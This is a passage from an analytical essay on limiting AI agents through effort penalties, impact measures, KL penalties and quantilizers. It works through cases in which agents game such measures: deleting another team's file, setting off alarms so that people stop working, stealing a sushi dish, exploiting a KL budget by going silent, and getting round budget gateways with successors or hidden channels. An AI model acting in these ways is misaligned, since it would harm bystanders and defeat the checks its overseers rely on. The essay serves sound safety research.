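| 0.2 | Deletes the other team's file | Does nothing |

Language models are not pure maximizers, and many would probably leave the other team's file alone at first, so the interesting result is how the rate of damage changes as λ rises. With the file in one piece, raising λ from 0 to 0.02 increases the harmful plan's advantage over the careful one from 0.04 to 0.22, so damage should become more common. With the file in fourteen pieces, the same change turns a 0.04 advantage into a 0.04 disadvantage, so damage should become rarer. If damage fell equally in both versions, the main objection to effort penalties would look much weaker for present-day agents.

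Researchers could begin by telling a model the penalty for each call. This is quick but would mainly test how the model responds to an instruction to save effort. For a proper test, they would train separate copies of one model, each under a different value of λ. They would include a copy at zero, since training on the task may encourage damage even without a penalty. They would then try the copies on new tasks and record whether the agent freed the space, whether it harmed the other team and whether it gave up. If they recorded only harm, a penalty so high that the agent does nothing would look like a success.

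Distinguishing a 10% damage rate from a 20% rate takes roughly 200 runs per condition by the usual statistical standards. The six conditions in the table would therefore need about 1,200 runs, far fewer than Vaid's 20,111 agents. Training would cost more than the runs, because each condition would need several trained copies to account for differences between copies trained in the same way.

The same setup could test the argument that the effort of discovering a drastic plan protects people. Researchers would penalize reasoning tokens as well as calls, and in half of the runs they would leave a note on the disk recording that someone once freed space by deleting the other team's file. If the argument is right, damage should be rare without the note and much more common with it. If the note makes little difference, the agents didn't need it to find the plan.

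## Would a wider definition of effort close the gap?

Deleting another team's file may count as low effort only because the penalty leaves out much of the work involved. Designers could also count the agent's planning, the work of any successor, or all the work that its action sets off. Some of these wider measures penalize plans that a count of calls or joules misses. But a measure that penalizes every extreme plan has to depend on what happens outside the agent, so it is no longer a measure of effort.

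### Two buttons that take the same push

Suppose an agent can press either of two identical buttons, and each takes the same finger movement, force and energy to press. One turns on a lamp, and the other starts a self-sustaining process, such as machines building copies of themselves.

Let h be a full record of what the agent does, and let its effort be some number E(h) that designers calculate from that record. Both buttons give the same h, and therefore the same E(h). This means that no formula B(E) can limit how much an agent with effort E changes the world. Pressing either button takes one unit of effort, so the limit for both would be B(1), but the process behind the second button can grow past B(1), however large that number is.

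The proof holds for any choice of E. Designers can square the force, add the time or replace the penalty with a cap, and pressing either button still counts as the same effort. If one button takes slightly more effort because it is farther away, an electrician could swap the wires behind the wall so that the nearer button starts the process.

The agent may still press the right button. When the penalties are equal, the rest of its score determines its choice, and an agent scored only on light gains nothing from a growing crowd of machines. The proof also assumes that anything could be behind the wall. In a sealed room that contains only a lamp and a bell, a push can do little harm, but that is because of the room rather than the penalty.

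Counting the agent's planning as effort doesn't help distinguish two plans that take equal effort to carry out if they are also equally easy to find. Suppose an agent can press either of two buttons, each labeled with its result. The agent reads both labels, works out which result serves its goal better and presses that button. It does the same computation whichever button it picks. If the dangerous plan is harder to find, the extra planning does add to its effort, but labeling the buttons removes that difference.

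Without labels, the agent can't tell the buttons apart, so it predicts the same result for both. Even a penalty on predicted effects would treat them alike. The penalty could distinguish them only if the agent or its designers knew what was behind the wall.

### From the agent's own effort to all the work that follows

A third button would start a ready-made successor that does 10,000 units of work. Each push would take one unit of effort, and the planning would take two. The table shows how much effort each measure would count.

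| What the measure counts | Lamp | Self-sustaining process | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions and energy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its actions, energy and computation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All of that, plus the effort of everything it builds or starts running | Slightly over 3 | 3 for a flood, no limit for self-copying machines | 10,003 |
| All work that follows from its action | Grows while the lamp is on | Grows while the process continues | At least 10,003 |

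The successor registers as high effort if designers count whatever the agent builds or starts running. That definition misses a flood, since the agent doesn't build the water, so designers would have to count everything that follows from the agent's actions.

### Charging for a successor's effort

This charge can make the robot with the 10,000-day chore score higher by doing the chore by hand than by building a successor. Suppose the successor also needs one unit of effort a day, and the robot's total now counts that effort as well as the 500 units for building it. The total is then 10,500 units, 500 more than doing the chore by hand. At λ = 0.00005, the score for building falls from 0.875 to 0.375, while the score for doing the chore by hand stays at 0.40.

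The robot can still delegate when that saves work. A successor that needs a tenth of a unit a day brings the total to 1,500 units, and building an efficient machine isn't extreme. Arbital similarly allows for a successor that is mild enough.

Engineers have begun to charge agents in this way, mainly to control bills. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a system of four agents in which two got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000. Under Ye and Tan's rule, the budgets an agent gives its workers may not total more than its own. They tested the rule on a chain of three research agents, and none of the 50 trials broke it. One worker did use 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor halted it. The monitor can act only between calls to the language model, because a call's token count isn't available until the call ends.

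*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a small example of how agents can overspend a budget even when it is divided correctly. A coordinator is allowed two payments and lets workers A and B make one each. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software assumes that A has crashed and takes its allowance back. B spends that allowance too. Then A's original payment goes through, and the agents have made three payments on a budget for two.

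Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep an uncertain payment on the books until authenticated proof shows that it happened or can no longer happen. They prove that the agents' total spending then stays within the original budget, however often they delegate. Their theorem requires every protected action to pass through a gateway that first verifies the agent's authority. Zhu and Wang place hidden channels and credentials that bypass the gateway "outside the theorem". The accounting can therefore cover a successor that runs on its owner's servers and spends through its owner's accounts, but not one that the agent has started on a stranger's computer.

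*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) lists ways an agent could get around restrictions that depend on its identity, including copying itself elsewhere, building successors and using other tools. To penalize all of these, designers would need a general definition of a successor, which Armstrong doubts anyone can supply. One of the harder cases in *The subagent problem is really hard* is an idea that spreads through the population and makes everyone who holds it work for the AI. Designers who count those people's labor as the AI's effort are close to counting all work in the world, but leaving it out makes persuasion the low-effort way for the AI to delegate.

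Even a perfect definition of effort would give the two buttons the same penalty. An agent's successor can scrape a groove in a dam as easily as the agent can, and the penalty would count only the small effort of scraping. Counting successors' effort stops an agent from hiding effort in another machine, but it doesn't make effort a better measure of an action's effects.

Zhu and Wang's budgets can also include "risk units", so designers could assign more of these units to actions they know to be dangerous, such as opening a sluice. This would distinguish between the buttons, but only where the designers had anticipated the danger. The extra units would also reflect the action's likely effects, since opening a sluice may take no more effort than switching on a lamp.

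### Charging for all the work that follows

Counting everything an action sets off solves the dam problem, because the flood released 98 million joules and the robot's ten trips took only about 9,800. The flood is only one percentage point more likely than the trips to fill the cauldron, so a robot penalized for the flood's energy carries the water at any λ from about one ten-billionth to about one ten-thousandth of a point per joule. Designers could misjudge λ by a factor of many thousands and still get the careful plan.

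Unfortunately, harmless acts can set off just as much work. A ten-watt lamp left on for a year uses 315 million joules, more than three times the energy of the flood. If a user asks an AI office assistant to call fifty people to a one-hour meeting, the assistant might spend a minute on the email and be penalized for fifty hours of other people's work. Good advice or a useful design can lead to far more work.

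It is also unclear where the count should end. Arbital's *Low impact* points out that every event affects every later event, since even the twitch of a thumb sends out tiny gravitational ripples. If the count includes all work that an action affects, every action gets the same enormous penalty, so the penalty no longer influences what the agent does.

Designers could avoid tracing causes by adding up all the work that anyone does after the agent acts. Let W(a) be that total if the agent takes action a, and let W₀ be the total if it does nothing. The charge is then

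λ × W(a) = λ × W₀ + λ × (W(a) − W₀)

The term λ × W₀ is the same for every action, so it can't affect the agent's choice. The remaining term is negative whenever the agent reduces the amount of work in the world, so the agent gains by stopping other people's work.

Suppose the fifty office workers each have eight hours of work left, and λ is 0.001 points per hour. An assistant that sets off the fire alarm and sends everyone home avoids the penalty for 400 hours of work, which raises its score by 0.40. If it could shut down a city of 100,000 workers for a day, it would gain 800 points, while its task earns it only one. It might be able to do this with one command that cuts the power. The wider measure therefore creates an incentive for the kind of low-effort extreme strategy it was meant to discourage. Lowering λ shrinks the gain but doesn't remove it.

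*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes similar interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent incurred a penalty if the world could no longer return to its starting state, whoever had caused the change. Nobody can restore a dish after the customer has eaten it, so the agent took the sushi off the belt. It could have reached its own goal in the same number of steps without touching the dish, and an agent with no penalty left the dish alone. The penalty was on irreversible change, not effort, but like the office assistant, the agent interfered because it was penalized for what other people did.

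### Charging only for the difference

The natural fix is to penalize the agent only for work that would not have happened without it. Subtracting W₀ is not enough, because the fire alarm lowers the total by 400 hours and the agent would still be rewarded for it. Designers could set negative penalties to zero, but the agent could then summon fifty people to one meeting and avoid a penalty by canceling another of the same size.

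To prevent such trades, designers have to compare activities one by one and charge for decreases as well as increases:

charge = λ × Σ |wᵢ(a) − wᵢ(0)|

Here wᵢ(a) is the amount of activity i after the agent's action, and wᵢ(0) is the amount if the agent does nothing. The false alarm now results in a penalty for 400 hours instead of a credit, and swapping the meetings results in a penalty for 100 hours.

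This formula measures how much the agent has changed the world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes methods for avoiding side effects in the same terms. These methods set a baseline, often a world in which the agent takes no action, and penalize departures from it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests either penalizing change to the environment or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. Designers can thus keep the penalty weight and the cap but apply them to impact.

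A measure that assigns the same penalty to both buttons can't limit the effects of a push. To assign different penalties, it has to include events behind the wall, and designers have to decide which ones. They then lose the main attraction of an effort penalty, which was that Mickey needed only a meter on the robot.

Those decisions are hard to make without relying on human values. In Arbital's example of the pink cars, we want people to notice the new color, but we don't want self-copying machines in the paint to keep spreading, and both are consequences of a finished paint job. Krakovna said in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast that an impact measure probably can't be useful if it ignores human values altogether. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment found the same difficulty with penalties on thinking. The penalty should count the thinking an agent delegates to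 a successor, but not all the thinking humans will do in the future, and it is hard to write a rule that separates the two.

The first half of the dilemma is proven, but the second half allows some exceptions, because a measure can depend on one aspect of the outside world and ignore the rest. For example, a fixed penalty of 1,000 units for starting another program distinguishes the successor from the lamp without any baseline or forecast. Zhu and Wang's gateway does something similar for payments and messages. Designers can use such rules wherever they control the agent's channels to the outside world, but each rule covers only the effects they list.

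Another option is to penalize the agent for all work its action sets in motion and give no credit for work it prevents. The agent would then gain nothing from the false alarm. But it would still gain by preventing people from reacting to what it had done. Arbital raises the concern that an AI might obscure people's vision so that they can't see their cars are pink. The rule also still needs a baseline. If the dam would have overflowed an hour later anyway, designers can't say how much of the flood the robot set in motion without asking what would have happened otherwise.

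### Could a different unit of effort escape the dilemma?

Clock time has an advantage over energy and computation because an agent can't delegate it. A penalty for each day until the task is done applies whether the agent or its successor does the work. But both buttons take the same time to press, and an impatient agent may prefer a successor that works fast and hard.

A reader of Kinniment's post proposed penalizing the consumption of negentropy, roughly the capacity to do useful work, and argued that this would make the system "genuinely bounded". Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem* lists a limit on negentropy among the restrictions that an AI can evade with a subagent. Who is right depends on whose consumption counts. If the penalty covers only the agent's own consumption, a subagent can consume negentropy without penalty. Counting all consumption makes the limit a physical one,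 but it then also covers the lamp, the office workers and every living thing, so the agent again gains by shutting them down.

Designers could instead penalize the effort it would take to undo the result. This separates the two buttons, because one more push turns off the lamp, whereas in the unstable system described earlier, an effect that took 0.004 units of effort to cause took at least 2,000,000 to reverse. Krakovna and colleagues test a related measure. They score how easily an agent can return to a given state as γᴺ, where N is the number of steps it needs and γ is a constant such as 0.99. The penalty is 1 minus that score. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is about 0.10 for a state ten steps away and 1 for a state the agent can never reach again.

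This measure still counts the agent's steps, but designers must first choose which state the agent should be able to return to. Choosing the starting state led to the stolen sushi. If they instead choose the state that would have occurred without the agent, the measure becomes an impact penalty. Many ordinary tasks also involve changes that nobody can undo, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. And because the maximum penalty is 1, an agent that has broken one vase gets no additional penalty for breaking a hundred.

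Human labor is perhaps the most intuitive unit of effort. Designers could penalize the agent for the hours that people would normally need to produce the same result. This works well against overproduction. If a person needs ten hours to paint a car, an agent that paints a thousand cars instead of one incurs a penalty for 9,990 extra hours, even if it did the job with a single command.

The flood is a harder case. At five minutes a bucket, a person would need about 8,300 hours to carry 1,000 tonnes of water into the workshop, but could cut a groove in the dam in perhaps an hour. If the penalty is based on the quickest human method, it stays small for the extreme plan, because people can take the same shortcuts. If designers rule out such shortcuts, they need a standard for what counts as normal labor, and many disasters have no laborious version. For example, nobody would populate Australia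 with rabbits by carrying in 200 million of them. The wider definition is especially weak against destructive acts, since a person can delete a database as quickly as an agent can.

Penalizing an agent for human hours also penalizes it for being useful. An agent that writes a program that would have taken a person 1,000 hours receives a penalty for all of them, even if the user asked for the program. Designers could instead penalize only the hours beyond those required by the ordinary way of doing the task.

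For everyday tasks, software can already roughly estimate how long a person would take. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, used a language model to estimate how many minutes an experienced person would need for each user's request. On 1,000 programming-contest problems, the estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. However, a penalty on extreme plans would have to cover results that nobody requested, which these estimates did not.

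Few tasks have measured human times, especially long ones. *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that METR's timings cover 170 tasks and that each new kind of task requires another study with human participants. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines a later version of METR's collection, in which 31 tasks are estimated to take people at least eight hours, only five of which have been timed. The longest measured time in the paper's sample is 18.5 hours. An extreme plan might do work that would take people thousands of years, so designers would have to set its penalty by extrapolating far beyond any task that anyone has timed.

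## Does it help to measure effort as departure from normal behaviour?

Designers could penalize an agent for how unusual its action is instead of how much work it takes. Scraping a groove in a dam, for example, is less work than carrying ten buckets, but almost nobody with a cauldron to fill would do it. This approach requires a base distribution, meaning the probabilities of actions under some ordinary, trusted way of behaving, such as what people would do in the same job. No measure of the agent's own exertion can distinguish the two identical buttons, but this penalty can if people normally press one and leave the other alone. If nobody knows what the buttons do, people press both equally often and the penalties are equal again.

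### Improbability in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to count improbability in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post from October 2008. Take all the outcomes that an agent would like at least as much as the one it got, and let p be the probability of getting one of them if nobody were steering. Then

optimization power = log₂(1 ÷ p)

An outcome in the best millionth has a power of about 20 bits.

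This formula is a poor penalty because it rates outcomes. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't come up heads on its next flip. About half of all outcomes satisfy that goal, so the AI can never score more than about one bit. This is true even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a star, to power an endless search for evidence that the coin still exists.

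A penalty has to rate the action rather than its result. Building a Dyson sphere in response to a coin toss is extremely improbable under ordinary behavior, even though the result of doing so is not.

Other commenters complained that Yudkowsky's measure ignores the resources an agent uses. In one example, a village idiot has more optimization power than Einstein because he knows the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. Ignoring resources is awkward in a definition of intelligence, but useful in a penalty meant to catch extreme plans that take little effort.

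### What a KL penalty charges

The usual measure of departure from a base distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the agent takes action a with probability P(a) and the base distribution gives it probability Q(a), then

KL = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) ÷ Q(a))

For each action, the ratio P(a) ÷ Q(a) is how many times as often the agent takes it as normal. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the actions the agent takes. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if the agent behaves normally and infinite if it ever takes an action with a base probability of zero.

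Developers of language models already use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a model to score well with a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's ratings. They subtract λ × KL from the score, with the original model as the base distribution, to keep the trained model's outputs in the range where the predicted ratings are reliable.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) call the best policy under this penalty an exponential tilt. The agent multiplies each action's base probability by e^(reward ÷ λ), then rescales so the results add up to 1. As the penalty weight λ rises, the agent returns to normal behaviour, whereas an agent under a high ordinary effort penalty does nothing.

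The KL penalty can therefore succeed where an effort penalty cannot. In the earlier comparison, no effort penalty made the agent prefer the careful plan (success 0.90) to an extreme plan (success 0.999) that took only 3 units of effort. If people choose the extreme plan one time in a million and the careful plan otherwise, an agent with a KL penalty of λ = 0.02 per nat chooses the extreme plan with probability 0.014%, regardless of how much effort that plan takes.

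The designers still have to choose λ well. At λ = 0.01 the probability of the extreme plan is 2%, and at 0.005 it is 99.7%. The probability rises this quickly because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of an action's rarity. Making a one-in-a-million action certain counts as a departure of 13.8 nats from normal behaviour, and a one-in-a-billion action adds only 6.9 more. If Mickey gives a point for every cauldron and the extreme plan fills a million of them, λ has to be about 72,000 to keep the plan's probability below one half. At that weight, a gain of one point has almost no influence on the agent, so the agent would learn to fill a single cauldron hardly any better than people do.

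Using a rare action only occasionally costs very little. Raising its probability from one in a million to 1% costs

0.01 × ln(10,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

An agent that takes a rare action 1% of the time instead of one time in a million incurs the same penalty as an agent that calls heads 70% of the time instead of 50%. But if the rare action does a million points of harm, the expected harm rises from 1 point to 10,000.

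### Rewards with heavy tails

For some kinds of reward, the agent can gain as much as it likes for a KL penalty as close to zero as it likes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this and named it after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their condition is that the reward under the base distribution has a heavy tail, which means that very high rewards become rarer more slowly than any exponential:

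e^(sx) × P(reward > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every s > 0

If the condition holds, then for any target M and any budget ε, however small, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

The policy constructed in the proof raises the total probability of all rewards above a high cutoff t to c ÷ t. Those rewards each exceed t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly (c ÷ t) × ln(1 ÷ P(reward > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table shows the KL divergence of a policy that gains at least about 10 points in this way.

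| Cutoff t | Heavy tail: P(reward > t) = 1 ÷ t³ | Light tail: P(reward > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 nats | 9.67 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.15 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.00 nats |

Self-sustaining processes naturally produce heavy tails. Suppose a process starts at size 1 and grows exponentially at rate a, with a constant chance b per unit of time that some accident stops it. To pass size x it has to last for ln(x) ÷ a, which has probability x^(−b/a). If b is three times a, this is the heavy tail in the table. An agent with a reward proportional to the size of such a process could collect a huge average reward by starting it on rare occasions, though the limits of its surroundings would eventually stop the process growing.

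Kwa and colleagues mainly studied errors in the reward. If the errors have a heavy tail, some policies with almost no KL divergence earn an enormous reward but are no more useful than the original model. If the errors have a light tail and are independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty increases the true value, without limit if the true value is unbounded.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model were close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were also close to normal, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have meant a departure of 13.35 nats from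 normal behaviour for a gain of less than 0.03 points.

So the danger the theorem describes doesn't appear to apply to these reward models. Any upper limit on the reward, such as the 1 point for a full cauldron, also removes it. Kwa and colleagues add that a policy with a tiny KL divergence is only one of many that score well, and that training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. But they point out that an upper limit can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

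Light tails aren't enough for safety, because errors are probably not independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues use this to explain why optimizing harder against small reward models made the results worse in earlier experiments.

Some later work repairs the reward instead of the penalty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* considers an automated judge that wrongly favors a few rare bad outputs. The judge looks accurate on typical outputs, but strong training makes the bad ones common. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs with a combined probability of one in a million. By the paper's formulas, people could label 71 million typical outputs without finding enough of the errors to prevent this. Labeling about 1,540 outputs that training is likely to favor would find every bad output with 95% confidence. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, labels chosen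 this way reduced exploitation of the judge, while labels on typical outputs did not.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) goes further and trains the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Training without a KL penalty led to exploitation with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. Both methods depend on recognizing a bad output, which is harder when an action's harm appears years later.

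### An imitation of normal behavior

Designers rarely have the true probabilities of human actions, so they train a model to imitate people and use it as the base distribution. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this weakens the KL penalty even if the people it imitates would never do anything terrible.

A careful imitator doesn't rule out what its data leave open. Suppose it has watched people carry water for years, but never on a morning when the well was frozen. One theory is that they will behave as usual on such a morning. Another is that they will behave as usual until the well first freezes and then do whatever maximizes the reward. Both fit the data perfectly. The second takes slightly longer to describe, and a reasoner who favors simple theories halves its weight for each extra bit of description.

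If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the second theory about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent can wait for the well to freeze and then maximize the reward forever, with a one-time penalty of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. Over 10,000 later actions, that averages 0.0014 nats per action. A real clause would be longer, since it has to describe the goal and a way of searching for good plans, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its length doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved. More data help only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly. For example, developers of self-driving cars still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

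The proof concerns an idealized imitator that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real one. They had the language model Mixtral play a student and trained an agent to play the teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The base distribution was Mixtral's own behavior as a teacher. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1.

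With a KL budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student also stayed silent. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the original Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used the same strategy with moderate success. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a budget of 10 nats should roughly confine the agent to behavior that occurs in at least one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

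Silence also takes a teacher almost no effort, so an effort penalty would have encouraged it. Before settling on a budget, the researchers tried a fixed penalty per token. A low penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty high enough to prevent that kept the agent from learning anything. The effort penalty λ produced the same jump between extremes in the earlier comparison.

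The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behavior that people rarely show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether catastrophic plans are simple in this sense.

They propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps every reasonably well-supported theory of human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those theories gives it. Suppose one theory gives carrying water a probability of 0.9 and waiting 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then carries water with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.1, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the true theory is among those it keeps, it gives zero probability to any action that people would never take, so a finite KL budget rules that action out. The requests for help become rare over time. But nobody yet knows how to build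 a practical version, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may need a person's help immediately.

### A cap on the probability ratio

Another remedy is to penalise rare actions more steeply. In the five test environments of *Correlated Proxies* (2024), chi-squared divergence often prevented reward hacking better than KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence averages the square of the probability ratio over the base distribution and subtracts 1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. As the order approaches 1, it becomes KL divergence, and as the order grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio.

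The table applies these measures to the two changes that KL divergence treats alike.

| Measure | Calling heads 70% of the time instead of 50% | Raising an action from one in a million to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.15 | 4.6 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.16 | 100 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.4 | 10,000 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the average reward finite for many heavy tails where a fixed KL budget does not. Their result applies only to tails that shrink faster than any power of x, which excludes the 1 ÷ t³ example.

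A cap on the largest ratio covers that example too. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, designed an agent around such a cap and called it a quantilizer (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, and picks one of those actions at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution allows.

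The safety guarantee takes two lines to prove. The selected actions had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1, so the quantilizer has multiplied each of their probabilities by 1 ÷ q. (The action at the cutoff may get a smaller increase, and all actions below it get zero.) Hence P(a) ≤ Q(a) ÷ q for every action. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1 ÷ q) × Σ Q(a) × c(a)

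The last sum is the expected harm of normal behavior, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much expected harm as the people it imitates. Designers can get this bound without knowing what the harms are. Effort penalties were appealing for the same reason.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so an action with a base probability of one in a million gets a probability of at most one in 10,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats, but an agent limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats can take the same action 38% of the time. KL divergence is an average, so that agent can offset a very high ratio for one action with ordinary behavior the rest of the time. The quantilizer can't, because its cap applies to each action separately. If the action does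 a million points of harm, the expected harm from it is at most 100 points for the quantilizer and about 380,000 for the other agent.

The cap also limits how often a quantilizer hands its work to a successor. MIRI's summary notes that building a maximizer can be an excellent way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people almost never give this kind of job to a maximizer, a quantilizer will seldom do so. This protection shrinks as delegation becomes more common. If people start another AI agent for one job in a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it every time.

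Developers already use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n, so its probability of being picked is at most n times its probability of being written in a single attempt. Best-of-100 therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

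### Where the cap gives out

The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps. People take each step one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, so they complete the whole plan by chance one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make any option it chooses between up to ten times as likely. If it chooses one step at a time, it can therefore take all six steps with certainty. If it chooses between whole plans, it would follow this one at most one time in 100,000.

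Choosing whole plans is harder, since the agent has to compare long sequences of actions across every way events could unfold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to a standard class of many-step decision problems and gives an efficient algorithm. It generalizes earlier work on repeated choices, which assumes that the harm of one choice doesn't depend on the others. The six-step plan breaks that assumption because its harm comes from the steps in combination.

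The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. A limit of a hundred times the harm people would do may be acceptable only if those people are careful. If one programmer in a hundred would delete another team's file, as the agent did in the build-cache test, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do it every time. If the base distribution is an imitation of people, the same quantilizer could be up to a hundred times as likely as the imitator to choose an extreme plan, even one that real people would never choose.

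Ordinary behavior can also include large harms that equally large benefits cancel out on average. Suppose half of people's actions do 1,000 points of good that the utility function leaves out, and the other half do 1,000 points of harm. The average effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the agent's score can overrate an action but can't underrate it by more than a fixed amount. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

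Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring fraction of 3,835 recorded human attempts, did better than the reinforcement learner in all three games. They were clearly better than plain imitation of all the attempts only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

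Quantilizers give up performance by design. With q = 0.01, an agent picks at random from the best hundredth of what people would do, which is 6.6 bits of optimization. That is enough to fill a cauldron, since most people can do it. For a problem that people solve once in a trillion attempts, q would have to be around one in a trillion to make success likely. The agent could then do up to a trillion times as much expected harm as people do, and its cap would easily allow an extreme plan with a base probability of one in a million.

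## Can a penalty on impact cover what an effort penalty misses?

An impact penalty should apply to the low-effort extreme plans that an effort penalty misses, because it limits how much an agent changes the world, however little effort the change takes. It also differs from a quantilizer, which limits an agent by how people normally act. Designers of an impact penalty have to decide which changes count and what baseline to compare the world with.

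### From billions of questions to a few unrelated goals

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an agent the utility

U = u − μ × R

where u is the score for the task, with an upper limit, R is the impact, and μ is the weight of impact, as λ is the weight of effort. They compare a world in which the AI is on with a world in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. To keep that second world possible, they suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it.

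Every action moves some atoms, so R can't include every difference. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by millions or billions of varied readings, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any particular set of readings. The AI only estimates the readings, so nobody has to take them. An AI that took over the world would probably change many of them. An AI that happened to swing a close election by serving one voter a particular breakfast would get almost no penalty, because it could not have predicted the result.

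Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, penalizes an agent for closing off possibilities. For every possible state of the world, it compares how easily the agent could get there now with how easily it could have from the baseline, then averages the losses in reachability. Unlike the simpler measure described earlier, it penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, because breaking more vases closes off more states.

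Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), designers give the agent some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task and penalize it for changing how well it could pursue them. Its score for taking action a in situation s is

R(s, a) − μ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

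Here R(s, a) is the reward for the task, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could.

This formula distinguishes between the two identical buttons, one for a lamp and one for self-copying machines. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals. Each earns one point for every step on which it holds, and points count 1% less for each step of delay, so a goal that always holds earns a total of 100. Suppose also that the agent can't stop the machines once they start, and that after ten steps they have filled the yard and taken the lamp apart.

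| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Press the lamp button | Start the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
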